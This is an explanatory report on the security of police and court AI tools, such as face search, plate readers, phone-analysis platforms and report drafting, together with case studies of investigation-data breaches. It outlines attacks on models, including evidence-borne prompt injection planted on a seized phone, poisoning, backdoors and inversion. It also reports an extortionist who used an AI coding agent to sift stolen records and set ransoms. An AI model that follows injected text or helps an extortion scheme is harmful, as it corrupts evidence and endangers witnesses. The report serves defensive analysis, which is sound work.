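# Security of AI systems that hold criminal-investigation data: leaks, attacks and resilience requirements

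## The systems, the data they hold and who attacks them

Criminal-investigation data consists of the records that police, prosecutors and courts gather or produce while investigating and prosecuting crime, including case files, the contents of seized phones, intercepted communications, tips from the public, fingerprints, face images, and the names and addresses of witnesses. Agencies have kept these records on computers for decades and now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to process them. AI tools search faces and number plates, summarise a phone's messages, draft police reports and answer questions about a case. Each tool needs access to the records, and most create further copies of the data in summaries, indexes or search logs. All of them can give wrong output if someone tampers with their input.

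Security engineers classify the possible harms by which of three properties is lost. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. It is lost if an informant's name leaks to a suspect. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, or the output of a system that uses it, without authority. It is lost if someone doctors a photograph and detectives pursue the wrong man as a result. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. It is lost if a prosecutor cannot open the evidence on the morning of trial.

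### The systems in use

A face search takes a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and returns a ranked list of people who might be in the picture. A trained model turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures of the same person have embeddings that are close together, so the search compares faces by measuring the distance between their embeddings. An embedding stored for later comparison is called a face template, and the stored set of faces is called the gallery.

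The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used face search since 2011. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) limits the gallery to arrest and parole photographs and requires a case or complaint number for every request. It also requires an examiner, a peer and a supervisor to review a possible match before the detective receives it as a lead. The department's face unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, which describes a report by the city's police watchdog. British forces also run live face search, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in 20 live deployments over a year and recorded 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take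 shape*.

License plate readers log the cars that pass a camera. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, sends its footage to a database that officers can search in ordinary words, so they can look for a green sedan with a flag sticker without knowing its plate number. Many departments share their cameras through a nationwide network. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* puts the number of plate readers in the United States above 100,000, most of them Flock's. It also describes police stopping drivers in Colorado because the software had confused a zero with the letter O.

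Extraction software copies the contents of seized phones, and analysis software sorts them. The Israeli company Cellebrite sells a platform called Guardian Investigate, which keeps the data from many devices in one cloud store where investigators from several agencies work on it together. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones* describes how the platform maps a person's movements, looks for contradictions between witness statements and summarises messages. Software typically summarises text with a language model, a model trained to predict text. The platform also includes agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a database query or a web search, over several steps. Cellebrite's agents can take the email addresses on a phone and search online for the owner.

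The evidence that the platform saves time comes from a testimonial for Cellebrite, in which a Texas sheriff's office credits it with summarising a phone of 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time a person would need. In 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio*, Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union objects that often nobody can trace where an AI's conclusion came from. Cellebrite answers that analysts can open the source evidence behind a result. That helps only if they do open it, and they may not, because agencies buy such tools to avoid reading every message.

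Report drafting raises the same problem. From October to December 2026 the Phoenix police are testing Draft One, made by the American police supplier Axon. According to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), the officer uploads body-camera footage, the software transcribes the audio and writes a narrative, and the officer corrects it and signs that it is accurate. Every draft contains a deliberate error that the officer must find before signing. This tests whether the officer is paying attention, but it is less useful for catching errors like the one Fradella and White (2026) describe in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*. In an Australian trial of the same tool on a past case, the draft described earlier threats against a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were none. Only someone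 who remembered the conversation or replayed it would notice.

Case-file search tools let an officer ask questions about stored evidence. Axon (2026) announced in April that its Axon Assistant would access data in the company's evidence store and help officers research a case. These tools usually rely on retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages, stores an embedding of each, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and gives them to a language model to answer from. The British government plans a much larger system. Its PoliceAI hub, still in development in mid-2026, would connect case management, video, phone forensics and national databases across the forces of England and Wales, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI*. A single login with broad access rights on such a hub would be very valuable to an attacker.

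Courts use scoring tools such as the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey judges see before they decide whether to release a defendant ahead of trial. It uses a fixed formula to assign points based on the defendant's age, current charges, past convictions and missed hearings. Anyone who can change the records it uses can change the score, although a doctored photograph would have no effect.

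### What is particular to this data

Leaks of personal data from most organisations expose people to fraud and embarrassment, but a police leak can get someone killed, even if it contains no witness statements. NYPD rules allow face searches to identify victims and witnesses as well as suspects, so the search log alone may show who detectives believe saw a crime.

Unlike a bank card or password, a witness's face also cannot be replaced after a photograph or template of it leaks.

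An error in a face search can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. Biometric Update reports that in January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a face search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment first, but in this case the human check did not prevent the arrest. No attacker was involved, but someone able to deliberately cause the same false match would have had the same result.

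Suspects and their associates wrote much of the material in a criminal case, and some of them have strong reasons to mislead whoever reads it. This matters most for language models. By contrast, a company that uses a model on its own documents can mostly assume that its staff wrote them in good faith.

### Attacks on the models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for this field. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which classify or match, from generative systems, which write.

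The main classes of attack on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it; the altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from or, by extension, the gallery or document store it searches. A poisoner may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Privacy attacks extract information from a model. An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a given record was in the training data, or inversion to reconstruct a face or a text from the model's outputs or from a stored embedding.

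Generative systems can be poisoned too, and they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. This is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the document under examination as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that a stranger has typed into a web form. They call the attack direct when it comes from the system's user and indirect when a third party has placed the text in something the model will read. An indirect attack placed in the evidence itself is called evidence-borne prompt injection.

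Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker can at most send it queries, and an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Police forces should probably assume an adaptive attacker, because the NYPD names its face-search vendors in a public document and the watchdog's report names the individual products. Buyers also cannot get the kind of safety proof that cryptographers can sometimes give. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, and many defences were adopted because they worked in tests.

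*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, criticises the NIST scheme for listing model poisoning under three separate numbers according to the attacker's aim. The guide sorts attacks by technique instead and lists eleven. The third column below is perhaps the most useful for a police force, since it narrows down who could attempt each attack.

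| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Model extraction | Infers a model's workings from its answers | Very many queries | Confidentiality |
| B. Gathering training-data information | Works out or rebuilds what the model learned from; includes membership inference and inversion | Queries, or sight of the model's internals | Confidentiality |
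| C. Model poisoning | Tampers with the model or its training program | Access to either | All three |
| D. Data poisoning | Plants records in the training data | A way to add training data | Integrity, confidentiality |
| E. Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Control of an input, often with many queries or inside knowledge | Integrity |
| F. Energy-latency | Sends inputs that use up computing time | Ability to send inputs | Availability |
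| G. Prompt stealing | Reconstructs a user's prompt from the output | Sight of the output | Confidentiality |
| H. Prompt injection | Places instructions in text the model reads | Ability to send inputs, or to write something the model will read | Confidentiality, integrity; all three if it takes over the system |
| I. Code injection | Hides program code in a model file | A victim who loads the file | All three, through takeover of the system |
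| J. Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model to remove safeguards or bring out training data | Access to the retraining function or the model's internals | Confidentiality, integrity |
| K. Rowhammer | Flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells | Access to the physical memory | Confidentiality, integrity |

Neither work covers ordinary break-ins. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that general protections against intrusion are already in place, and the NIST publication leaves attacks on the underlying platform to older taxonomies. That division is sensible for a textbook, but an agency has to defend against both kinds of attack, because a thief can get the same witness statement by using a stolen password or by tricking the model.

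### A seized phone, from arrest to court

In a hypothetical case, detectives investigating a shooting arrest a man and seize his phone. It holds 40,000 messages, some documents and a photograph of him beside a man nobody can identify. Several of the messages are from a neighbour who saw the shooting and later rang the police tip line.

An examiner connects the phone to extraction software and copies its data. The laboratory stores the copy, a log of the work and a hash, which is a short string computed from the copy. If anyone changes the copy, recomputing the hash will almost certainly give a different string. The log and the hash begin the chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it. Examiners and system administrators can access the copy. An attacker could use a file on the phone to exploit a bug in the extraction software. An insider could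 also alter the copy before the hash is computed, and the hash would then match the altered version.

The examiner uploads the copy to a cloud platform. Detectives on the case, colleagues in partner agencies and, for maintenance, some of the vendor's engineers can open it there. A stolen login does the most damage at this stage, and an attacker needs no knowledge of AI to use one.

A detective then asks for a summary. The platform cuts the messages into passages, stores an embedding of each and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the summary. The system now holds an index, a summary and a record of the detective's questions, which together reveal the police theory of the case. Everyone with access to the file can read these, and the company that hosts the model may be able to as well. This step is also open to evidence-borne prompt injection. The suspect, or anyone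 who had ever sent him a message, could have left text on his phone meant to steer the summary away from a name. A thief who took only the index might try to reconstruct the neighbour's words from the embeddings, an attack called inversion.

The detective next sends the photograph of the unknown man to the face-search unit. The software computes an embedding, compares it with the gallery and returns candidates; an examiner picks one, and a report goes into the case file. Retention periods vary by force. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* reports that the Metropolitan Police deletes probe images from its handheld face-search pilot within 31 days unless disclosure duties require otherwise. In New York, the retention period for a case record depends on how the case ends. Access there is limited to trained examiners, who log in with a username and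 password, and vendors whose contracts require it.

An attacker could try to evade a match by altering the photograph being searched (the probe image), or poison the system by tampering with the gallery it is compared against. Human checks offer some protection against both, though less than the written rules suggest. According to Biometric Update, the New York watchdog found that about a third of the searches the police Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 had no supervisory review. It also found that the face-search products had editing tools beyond what policy allows, including a paintbrush, and an examiner who repaints a probe image changes the evidence, whatever the motive.

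Finally the detective sends the file to the prosecutor, who must give the defence the material that disclosure law requires, and both sides file papers with the court. At least four parties now hold records from the one phone: the police, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the court. Each has its own staff, passwords and suppliers, and a breach at any of them could expose the neighbour's messages. If the lawyers or court staff run language models over the filings, attackers have another opportunity for prompt injection. A judge deciding on release may look at a risk score, which an altered conviction record would change. An extortion group that locks the court's servers in the week of the hearing could delay the case without accessing the files on the phone.

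### Who attacks, and why

The suspect in a case has the clearest motive to attack the system. He may want it to overlook a message or fail to match a face, or he may simply want to delay the investigation. He also has an unusual advantage. An attacker's possible capabilities, according to Vassilev and colleagues, include "resource control", the power to modify documents that a model will later take in. A suspect has that power over the data on his own phone before the police obtain it, and he needs no access to their network.

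Organised crime groups want to know who is informing on them and what the police already have. They can pay for this information, so a clerk or a contractor's technician is as useful to them as a hacker. Extortion groups care little about the content as long as the victim will pay to get it back or keep it private. Investigation files give victims strong reasons to pay, because court deadlines make recovery urgent and publication could endanger people. Foreign intelligence services, by contrast, gain most by staying unnoticed for months while they learn which of their officers are under investigation, whose phones are tapped and who has been giving information.

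Activists want to expose what they find, and people disagree about who counts as an activist and who counts as a security researcher. In December 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber with no formal training in security, found at least 70 Flock cameras open to the internet with no password. Someone with worse intentions could have watched the same feeds. Flock has described Jordan and similar critics as activists who want to defund the police.

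Insiders are hard to guard against because they already have login credentials. Engadget, drawing on other outlets' reporting, counts dozens of documented cases in which officers used Flock to follow former partners and others. The company reports 15 incidents and credits its own audit features with exposing them. In most of the cases, the stalking was discovered only after the victim looked up her own plate in a public search tool, so neither count is a good guide to how many cases went unnoticed. Insiders can also misuse a system they can't access directly by asking someone who can. One NYPD investigator got a Fire Department official to run a face search of a protester in Clearview AI, an outside system, and a judge later found that this plainly broke department policy.

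## How investigation data is stolen or exposed

People who have taken investigation data in recent years mostly used someone's password, a supplier's system or a device with no password. The same passwords and suppliers also give access to AI tools, so the breaches described here matter to anyone who runs AI on this data, even though none of them required an attack on a model.

### Stolen passwords

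The intrusion into the French Interior Ministry in late 2025 is unusually well documented because the minister, Laurent Nuñez, had to answer questions about it in both chambers of parliament. It seems to have begun outside his ministry. *Un PC personnel, sept failles et les fichiers de la police* (Onizuka, 2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *Le Monde* that traced the intrusion to 19 September 2025. An Agriculture Ministry official in Burgundy was reading work email at home and followed a link to a fake site for music-editing software. The site infected the official's own computer with Rhadamanthys, an infostealer (malware that copies saved passwords, browsing data and the session data that keeps a user logged in).

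The thieves now had the work login of an official with fairly high privileges on the Agriculture Ministry's network. They also got into the official's personal Google Drive, which held an authentication certificate. Onizuka remarks that a home computer like this one should normally be well separated from the police files.

Nuñez's own account starts later, when the intruder took over several national police email accounts. Red Hot Cyber's *French Police Cyberattack Exposed* (2026), which covers his Senate hearing in January, reports that the intruder searched them for application names and for words related to passwords and secrets. Some staff had emailed each other their logins, which opened a portal to about 150 police applications. The intruder entered seven of them, including the Interpol records, the wanted persons file (Fichier des personnes recherchées, or FPR) and the criminal records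 file (Traitement d'antécédents judiciaires, or TAJ), which covers both suspects and victims in past investigations.

In December, during the inventory, Nuñez told the National Assembly that the theft covered a few dozen records so far (*Modernisation de l'État et cybersécurité*, reply to Poussier-Winsback). Public Sénat's *Cyberattaque contre le ministère de l'Intérieur* gives the exact figures he had by January: 72 full TAJ records out of 19 million, 23 full FPR records, and one of the ten Interpol records the intruder looked at.

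The intruder also took summary entries. In their reports of the hearing, Public Sénat and Red Hot Cyber both give about 3,000 for the FPR. For the TAJ, Public Sénat gives several thousand and Red Hot Cyber several tens of thousands, so the size of that loss is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Public Sénat is probably more reliable because it is the Senate's own television channel. A summary entry gives basic identity details but not the reason the person is in the file. It still shows that the person has been involved in a criminal case, and a reader could easily mistake a victim for a suspect.

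A user of the criminal forum BreachForums announced the hack, according to The Record's *France investigates Interior Ministry email breach and access to confidential files*. Euronews' *French interior ministry targeted in massive cyberattack, minister confirms* reports that a group claimed a far larger breach, saying without proof that it had accessed data on more than 16 million people. Nuñez called this false. Someone with a working TAJ login could perhaps have looked up almost anyone in the file, so the claim of access isn't absurd, but there is no public evidence that millions of records left the system.

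It is less clear when the ministry learned of the breach. Red Hot Cyber reports that the alert came on 25 November, when the national police noticed that someone had changed the passwords of several email accounts. But TRT World's *Hackers breach French interior ministry, access dozens of confidential files* reports that in December the ministry dated the email breach to the night of 11–12 December. The intruder may have come back, or the ministry may not yet have connected the two events. The last trace of the intruder dates from 16 December, three weeks after the alert.

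Police arrested a suspect the next day. The Paris prosecution service said he was born in 2003 and had already been convicted of similar acts in 2025 (Parquet de Paris, 2025). An investigating judge later placed him under formal investigation, and he went into pre-trial detention.

Nuñez told the senators that his staff had found no coherent pattern in the records the intruder chose, that none of them concerned a live case, and that the aim was to sell data. Unnamed sources in LeMagIT's *Cyberattaque au ministère de l’Intérieur* say instead that the intruder was looking up people in the French cybercrime scene, possibly to compile dossiers for settling scores. The 72 full records fit that explanation a little better, since a thief who wanted to sell data would have taken as much as possible, but the thousands of summaries fit it worse. If somebody wanted the records for revenge, the people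 in them may be in danger without knowing it. Nuñez said that the ministry had not contacted them, and he did not know whether the judicial authorities had.

According to Nuñez, the intruder could not enter any application that already had two-factor login, which requires a code or a device as well as a password. This is the most useful detail for other agencies. The same person got into other applications with the same stolen passwords, and the minister named two-factor login as the difference. This wasn't a controlled test, however, and nobody outside the investigation knows how hard the intruder tried.

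Afterwards the ministry put two-factor login on every application on that portal, reset the email passwords and closed about 1,000 disused accounts. Extending two-factor login to its other systems will take much longer, because the ministry has about 1,000 systems and 300,000 staff. Senator Laurence Harribey called this alarming and pointed out that senators already need two-factor login to file their expenses.

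Two-factor login would not fully protect against an infostealer. After a user logs in, the website stores a token in the browser so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the token can often continue the session without a password or code until the token expires or an administrator cancels it. Short sessions and logins tied to a particular machine reduce this risk, but keeping work accounts off home computers would have helped most in this case.

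In *Cyberattaque au ministère de l'intérieur et sécurisation des données sensibles*, Dessigny (2025) asked whether the government had ordered an independent audit and complained that it had given no clear assurance that the files were intact. Nuñez has since told the Senate that the intruder did not change or destroy anything. His assurance depends on the ministry's logs, which investigators used to trace the intruder through the seven applications and two other portals.

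A single login was also enough for an intruder to enter the face-search portal of the police in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu in May 2024, according to the police. They said the login was for an administrator's account with limited rights, such as creating users and seeing how many searches each had made, but people offering data online claimed to have much more. Even the access the police described is serious, because an intruder who can create users can give himself a login that looks legitimate and may keep working after the administrator changes the stolen password.

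Passwords for American police tools have leaked too. In November 2025 two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock. They cited evidence from the security firm Hudson Rock that infostealers had captured the passwords of at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Flock answered that 97 percent of its police customers had switched on two-factor login. The remaining 3 percent could still put others at risk because many departments share their cameras. A thief with one small department's login may be able to search the cameras of hundreds of others.

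### Suppliers

On 17 February 2026 the FBI opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Staff had noticed unusual log information, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). The system was unclassified, but it held personal details of people under investigation and data from pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. A pen register logs the numbers a phone line dials and a trap-and-trace order covers the numbers that call it, but neither records what anyone said.

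The FBI and the Justice Department told Congress in early March how the intruders had got in. Their techniques included "leveraging a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor's infrastructure to exploit FBI network security controls", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. The wording doesn't make clear whether they came through the internet provider itself or one of its suppliers. Either way, the FBI was relying on security controls at a company it doesn't run.

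The Justice Department later classed the breach as a "major incident", a category in federal information-security law, but has confirmed little else. Bloomberg's reporters saw the later notice to Congress, which did not name a culprit or describe the data taken. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the intruders had exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. It also describes the breach as suspected to be linked to China.

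The suspicion is plausible. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. An intelligence service that had taken such records from the phone companies would have good reason to look for them at the FBI. But motive is weak evidence of who did it, because Russia's services would like the same list. From the phone numbers alone, either country's services could learn which of their officers the FBI is watching.

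CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) reports another FBI incident, a suspected intrusion into the National Crime Information Center, the bureau's nationwide database of warrants and other records. It also reports that in 2023 hackers entered a system that the New York field office used in child sexual exploitation cases and that stored images from the Jeffrey Epstein investigation.

Tip lines require even more trust in suppliers, because the people who write to them often risk their safety. P3 Global Intel runs online tip lines for police and for Crime Stoppers programmes, which promise callers anonymity. In March 2026 a hacker claimed to have taken more than 8 million tips, totalling 93 gigabytes, from the platform. The hacker's figures are at least consistent with each other, since they work out at about 12 kilobytes a tip, which might be the size of a text record with a few details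 attached.

Removing the sender's name from a tip doesn't always protect the sender. If a tip describes a shooting as seen from a second-floor kitchen across the street, anyone who knows the street can guess who wrote it. Tips also name people who have never been charged, and some of those tips are mistaken or malicious. After a leak, someone falsely accused by a neighbour years ago could find the accusation circulating online.

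The same thing had happened on a larger scale in June 2020, when the transparency group Distributed Denial of Secrets published 269 gigabytes of police files known as BlueLeaks. The files came from more than 200 agencies whose websites ran on the platform of Netsential, a small company in Houston. The hackers therefore did not have to break into each agency's network, and an agency with strong passwords could still lose its files. The national association of fusion centers, offices where American police forces pool intelligence, concluded in a preliminary analysis that the attackers had probably used one customer's account and the platform's upload feature.

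### Handing evidence to the other side

Prosecutors and city lawyers increasingly use online transfer systems to hand over disclosure material (called discovery in the US), because body-camera footage and phone extractions are too large for email. In March 2026, a breach of the Los Angeles City Attorney's discovery system exposed a reported 337,000 files, or 7.7 terabytes.

Those files average about 23 megabytes each, which suggests they include a lot of video, audio and scanned paper. Their total size is more than 80 times that of the P3 data, but the size of a breach is a poor guide to its harm. A thief could read or search P3's 93 gigabytes of text with ordinary software. Before cheap transcription existed, a team would have needed months to watch and listen to the Los Angeles files.

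Discovery material is also unusually revealing because it contains the statements, names and recordings that lawyers consider relevant to one dispute, often arranged by subject. A police database, by contrast, holds a great deal of routine data about people who don't matter to any current case. An agency can limit the damage by deleting each discovery bundle from the transfer system once the other side has confirmed receipt. Someone has to be responsible for doing this, and a busy law office can easily leave the task unassigned.

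### Devices open to the internet

Benn Jordan used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find at least 70 Flock cameras that had no password. They were a model called Condor, which can turn and zoom to follow people. Visitors could watch the live video and open about a month of recordings and the administrators' control panels. Reporters from 404 Media confirmed that the streams were live by standing in front of a camera and watching themselves. Flock called the exposure a limited misconfiguration on a small number of devices and said it had fixed the problem. Flock may be right about the scale, but it learned of the problem from outsiders, and nobody has published a count of how many other people had watched.

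In 2025, the security researcher Jon Gaines reported several flaws in Flock's plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2, which are now listed in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They include a built-in password that the owner can't change and a debugging interface with inadequate access control. Flock replied that to exploit the flaws, an attacker would need physical access to the device and detailed knowledge of its hardware.

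This is a fair reply to the fear that someone could take over the whole network from a laptop. It is weaker as a general defence, because plate readers stand on poles beside public roads, where criminals could reach them with a ladder. An attacker's gain from one device is probably modest, since it holds only data on vehicles that recently drove past. The risk would be greater if many devices shared a password, because taking one apart would reveal how to enter the others.

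### Insiders

The Associated Press collected disciplinary records from American police agencies for 2013 to 2015 and found more than 325 cases in which an officer or employee was fired, was suspended or resigned after misusing a database. About 250 more cases ended in a reprimand or other lesser discipline. The reporters counted only cases that agencies had detected and were willing to disclose, so the true number was higher by an unknown amount.

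A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's license plate cameras 228 times over about four months to follow a former girlfriend and her new partner. The system requires a reason for every search, and he entered false ones, such as a missing child. Investigators can later use a false reason as evidence, but the requirement doesn't prevent the search because the software can't verify that a child is missing. To catch such a case early, someone would have to compare searches with case files or look for a plate that an officer searches repeatedly.

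Some insiders sell what they find. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database for money in an FBI sting. Prosecutors charged him under the main federal hacking statute, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The majority held that the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that Van Buren was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. Agencies can still discipline such officers, and prosecutors can use other laws, but the ruling makes agencies more reliant on technical limits on who may search for what.

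### Case material in public chatbots

Employees can also expose a case without meaning any harm. When someone pastes a statement into a public chatbot, a copy goes to the company that runs it, and the agency loses control of that copy even though no attacker is involved. Depending on the account and its settings, the company may keep the text, let staff review it or use it to train later models, which could then leak pieces of it.

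The fullest official finding comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where the information commissioner reported in September 2024 on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker had entered the child's name and details of the risks at home into ChatGPT. The resulting report described a doll, which the father had used for sexual purposes, as a sign that the parents were supporting the child's development with toys.

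The worker's use of ChatGPT both breached confidentiality and introduced a dangerous error into evidence, and that error did more to reveal the breach than any security control. The phrasing of the report did not match the worker's training. The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited the site in the second half of 2023. These visits do not prove that anyone entered case material, and the commissioner did not claim that they did, but he ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff.

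In a footnote to her November 2025 opinion, US federal judge Sara Ellis described an immigration agent in Chicago who gave ChatGPT a one-sentence account of an encounter and several images, then asked it to write a narrative for his report. She had seen this while reviewing agents' body-camera footage. She was mainly concerned about the accuracy of such reports. Whether the images leaked depends on what kind of account he used, which she doesn't specify in the footnote.

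Regulators dealt with a similar problem before chatbots became popular. Some Swedish police officers had been sending pictures to Clearview AI, an American face-search company, without their employer's approval. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, then about 300,000 dollars, and ordered them to have the company erase the pictures as far as possible. That qualification matters because the Swedish police have little power to check what a company in New York has deleted.

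Banning chatbots only partly stops workers from pasting investigation material into them. Pasting saves time, so workers will be tempted to use their own phones if the office blocks the site. An approved tool under the agency's own contract removes that temptation but creates another store of sensitive data, with its own logins and suppliers.

### Breaches of AI systems and breaches of databases

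Headlines about hacked police AI can refer to two different events. An intruder may break into the AI system itself, meaning the model and the components built around it, such as a gallery, index, search log or user portal. Or the intruder may take data from the database that feeds the AI without accessing the AI itself. The cases above are divided on this basis below.

| Case | What the intruder or outsider reached | Part of an AI system? | Way in |
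|---|---|---|---|
| French Interior Ministry, 2025 | Email accounts, then TAJ, FPR and Interpol records | No | Passwords left in email |
| Tamil Nadu police, 2024 | Face-search portal | Yes | Administrator's login, according to the police |
| FBI surveillance records, 2026 | Pen-register and trap-and-trace system | No | Infrastructure connected with an internet provider |
| P3 Global Intel, 2026 | Tips from the public, by the hacker's account | No | A supplier's platform |
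| Los Angeles City Attorney, 2026 | Discovery files | No | The transfer system |
| Flock Condor cameras, 2025 | Live and recorded video, control panels | Yes | No password |

In February 2020 the facial recognition company Clearview AI told its customers that an intruder had obtained its client list, along with the number of accounts each client had and how many searches it had run. Clearview said that its servers and the searches themselves were safe. The client list was sensitive because many police forces had not told the public that they used the product.

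Even where the target was an AI system, the intruders broke in as they would into an ordinary website or camera. Nobody reconstructed a face from a template or tricked a model into revealing a file. They didn't need to, because a working password gives access to the original records in readable form, while an attack on a model usually recovers only part of the data, with some uncertainty. An agency with limited money should therefore fix weaknesses in its logins and supplier contracts before it buys protection against attacks on models.

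This record may be incomplete, because in almost every case someone noticed the intruder doing something conspicuous, such as changing a password, leaving odd log entries or boasting online. A person who slowly extracted information from a case-file assistant by asking it questions would look much like a detective at work. The known cases show that attackers have not needed such methods so far, but agencies might have missed attacks that used them. Language models have also been reading case files for only a few years, which limits the evidence.

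### What AI changes

Buyers connect AI tools to more sources because this improves the tools' answers. The French intruder had to find a separate way into each application and got into seven of about 150. If one assistant could have searched all 150 on a detective's behalf, the intruder would have needed only that detective's login. Britain's planned PoliceAI hub would carry the same risk. An assistant can limit the damage if it checks the user's right to see each record, but not if it runs under a single account of its own with broad access.

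Pressure for wider access also comes from outside the police. Marie-Agnès Poussier-Winsback told the minister in December that parliament was about to examine an anti-fraud bill that would open certain government files to operators outside the administration. Each new group of users adds home computers and reused passwords that could expose the data.

AI also makes stolen data easier to use. The intruder in France searched mailboxes by keyword, which finds a password only if the writer used the expected word. A language model can search by meaning, so it could pick out every message in which a witness seems frightened, even if nobody wrote "witness" or "afraid". Much investigation data used to be partly protected by its volume, because nobody would listen to 10,000 hours of interviews to find one name. A thief can now transcribe them with speech recognition software and search the text.

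Criminals have begun to use AI models to analyse stolen data. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an extortionist had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including emergency services. He used the model to go through stolen financial records and decide how large a ransom to demand. Witness statements would be no harder for a model to read than financial records.

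Investigators buy AI platforms to produce transcripts, summaries, links between people and a searchable index. If a thief steals these along with the original files, the slow part of analysing the files is already done. Summaries need particular care because they are short and easy to copy.

Each AI tool tends to bring more companies into contact with the data. A police force that once kept data extracted from phones on its own server may now depend on an analysis vendor, a cloud host and the developer of the language model, each with its own suppliers. The force can sign a contract with the vendor but may never learn the names of the companies further down the supply chain.

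In 2019, hackers stole images of travellers from a US Customs and Border Protection trial of face recognition at a land border. A subcontractor, Perceptics, had copied the images to its own network without the agency's authorisation, and the hackers broke into that network. The agency's own systems were not breached. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general later counted about 184,000 traveller images among the compromised data and found that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web.

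## Recovering personal data from models, face templates and text indexes

Suppose the judge in the shooting case described earlier seals the neighbour's statement and the police delete their copy. The search index may still hold an embedding of it. If the force has trained a language model on its case files, the model may have learned parts of the statement. If detectives once ran the neighbour's photograph through face search, a template may remain in a log or a backup. Deleting or locking a file does not affect data that software has already derived from it, so someone has to find that data and delete or lock it too.

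The table lists the ways people can recover personal data from models, face templates and text indexes, or from a search system that does not enforce access restrictions.

| Route | What the person starts with | What the person gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a language model | Text that preceded the secret in the training data | The secret, such as a phone number | Ability to send prompts |
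| Membership inference | A record that may have been in the training data | A judgement on whether it was | Prompts, usually with the probabilities the model assigns to words |
| Face-template inversion | A stolen template | A picture of the face | Use of the same face recogniser |
| Text-embedding inversion | A stolen embedding | The passage or its gist | Use of the same embedding model, or a close substitute |
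| Retrieval without permission checks | An ordinary question | Passages from other cases | A normal login |

All the success rates below come from laboratory experiments, most of which used public text or secrets that the researchers had planted. The test data closest to police files were German hospital records and Swiss court rulings. No published work appears to have demonstrated any of these recovery methods on a police system in use.

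### Language models that repeat their training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text and adjusting its parameters to make the correct token more likely. This mostly teaches it general patterns, but these can't predict a witness's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting the number by storing it. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output the number.

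Few agencies would train a model from scratch. The likelier risk is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on the agency's own text, for example to make its drafts follow the house style. Case files could end up in that text without anyone deciding to use them. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that the operator of a typical AI system keeps fine-tuning it on data from daily use.

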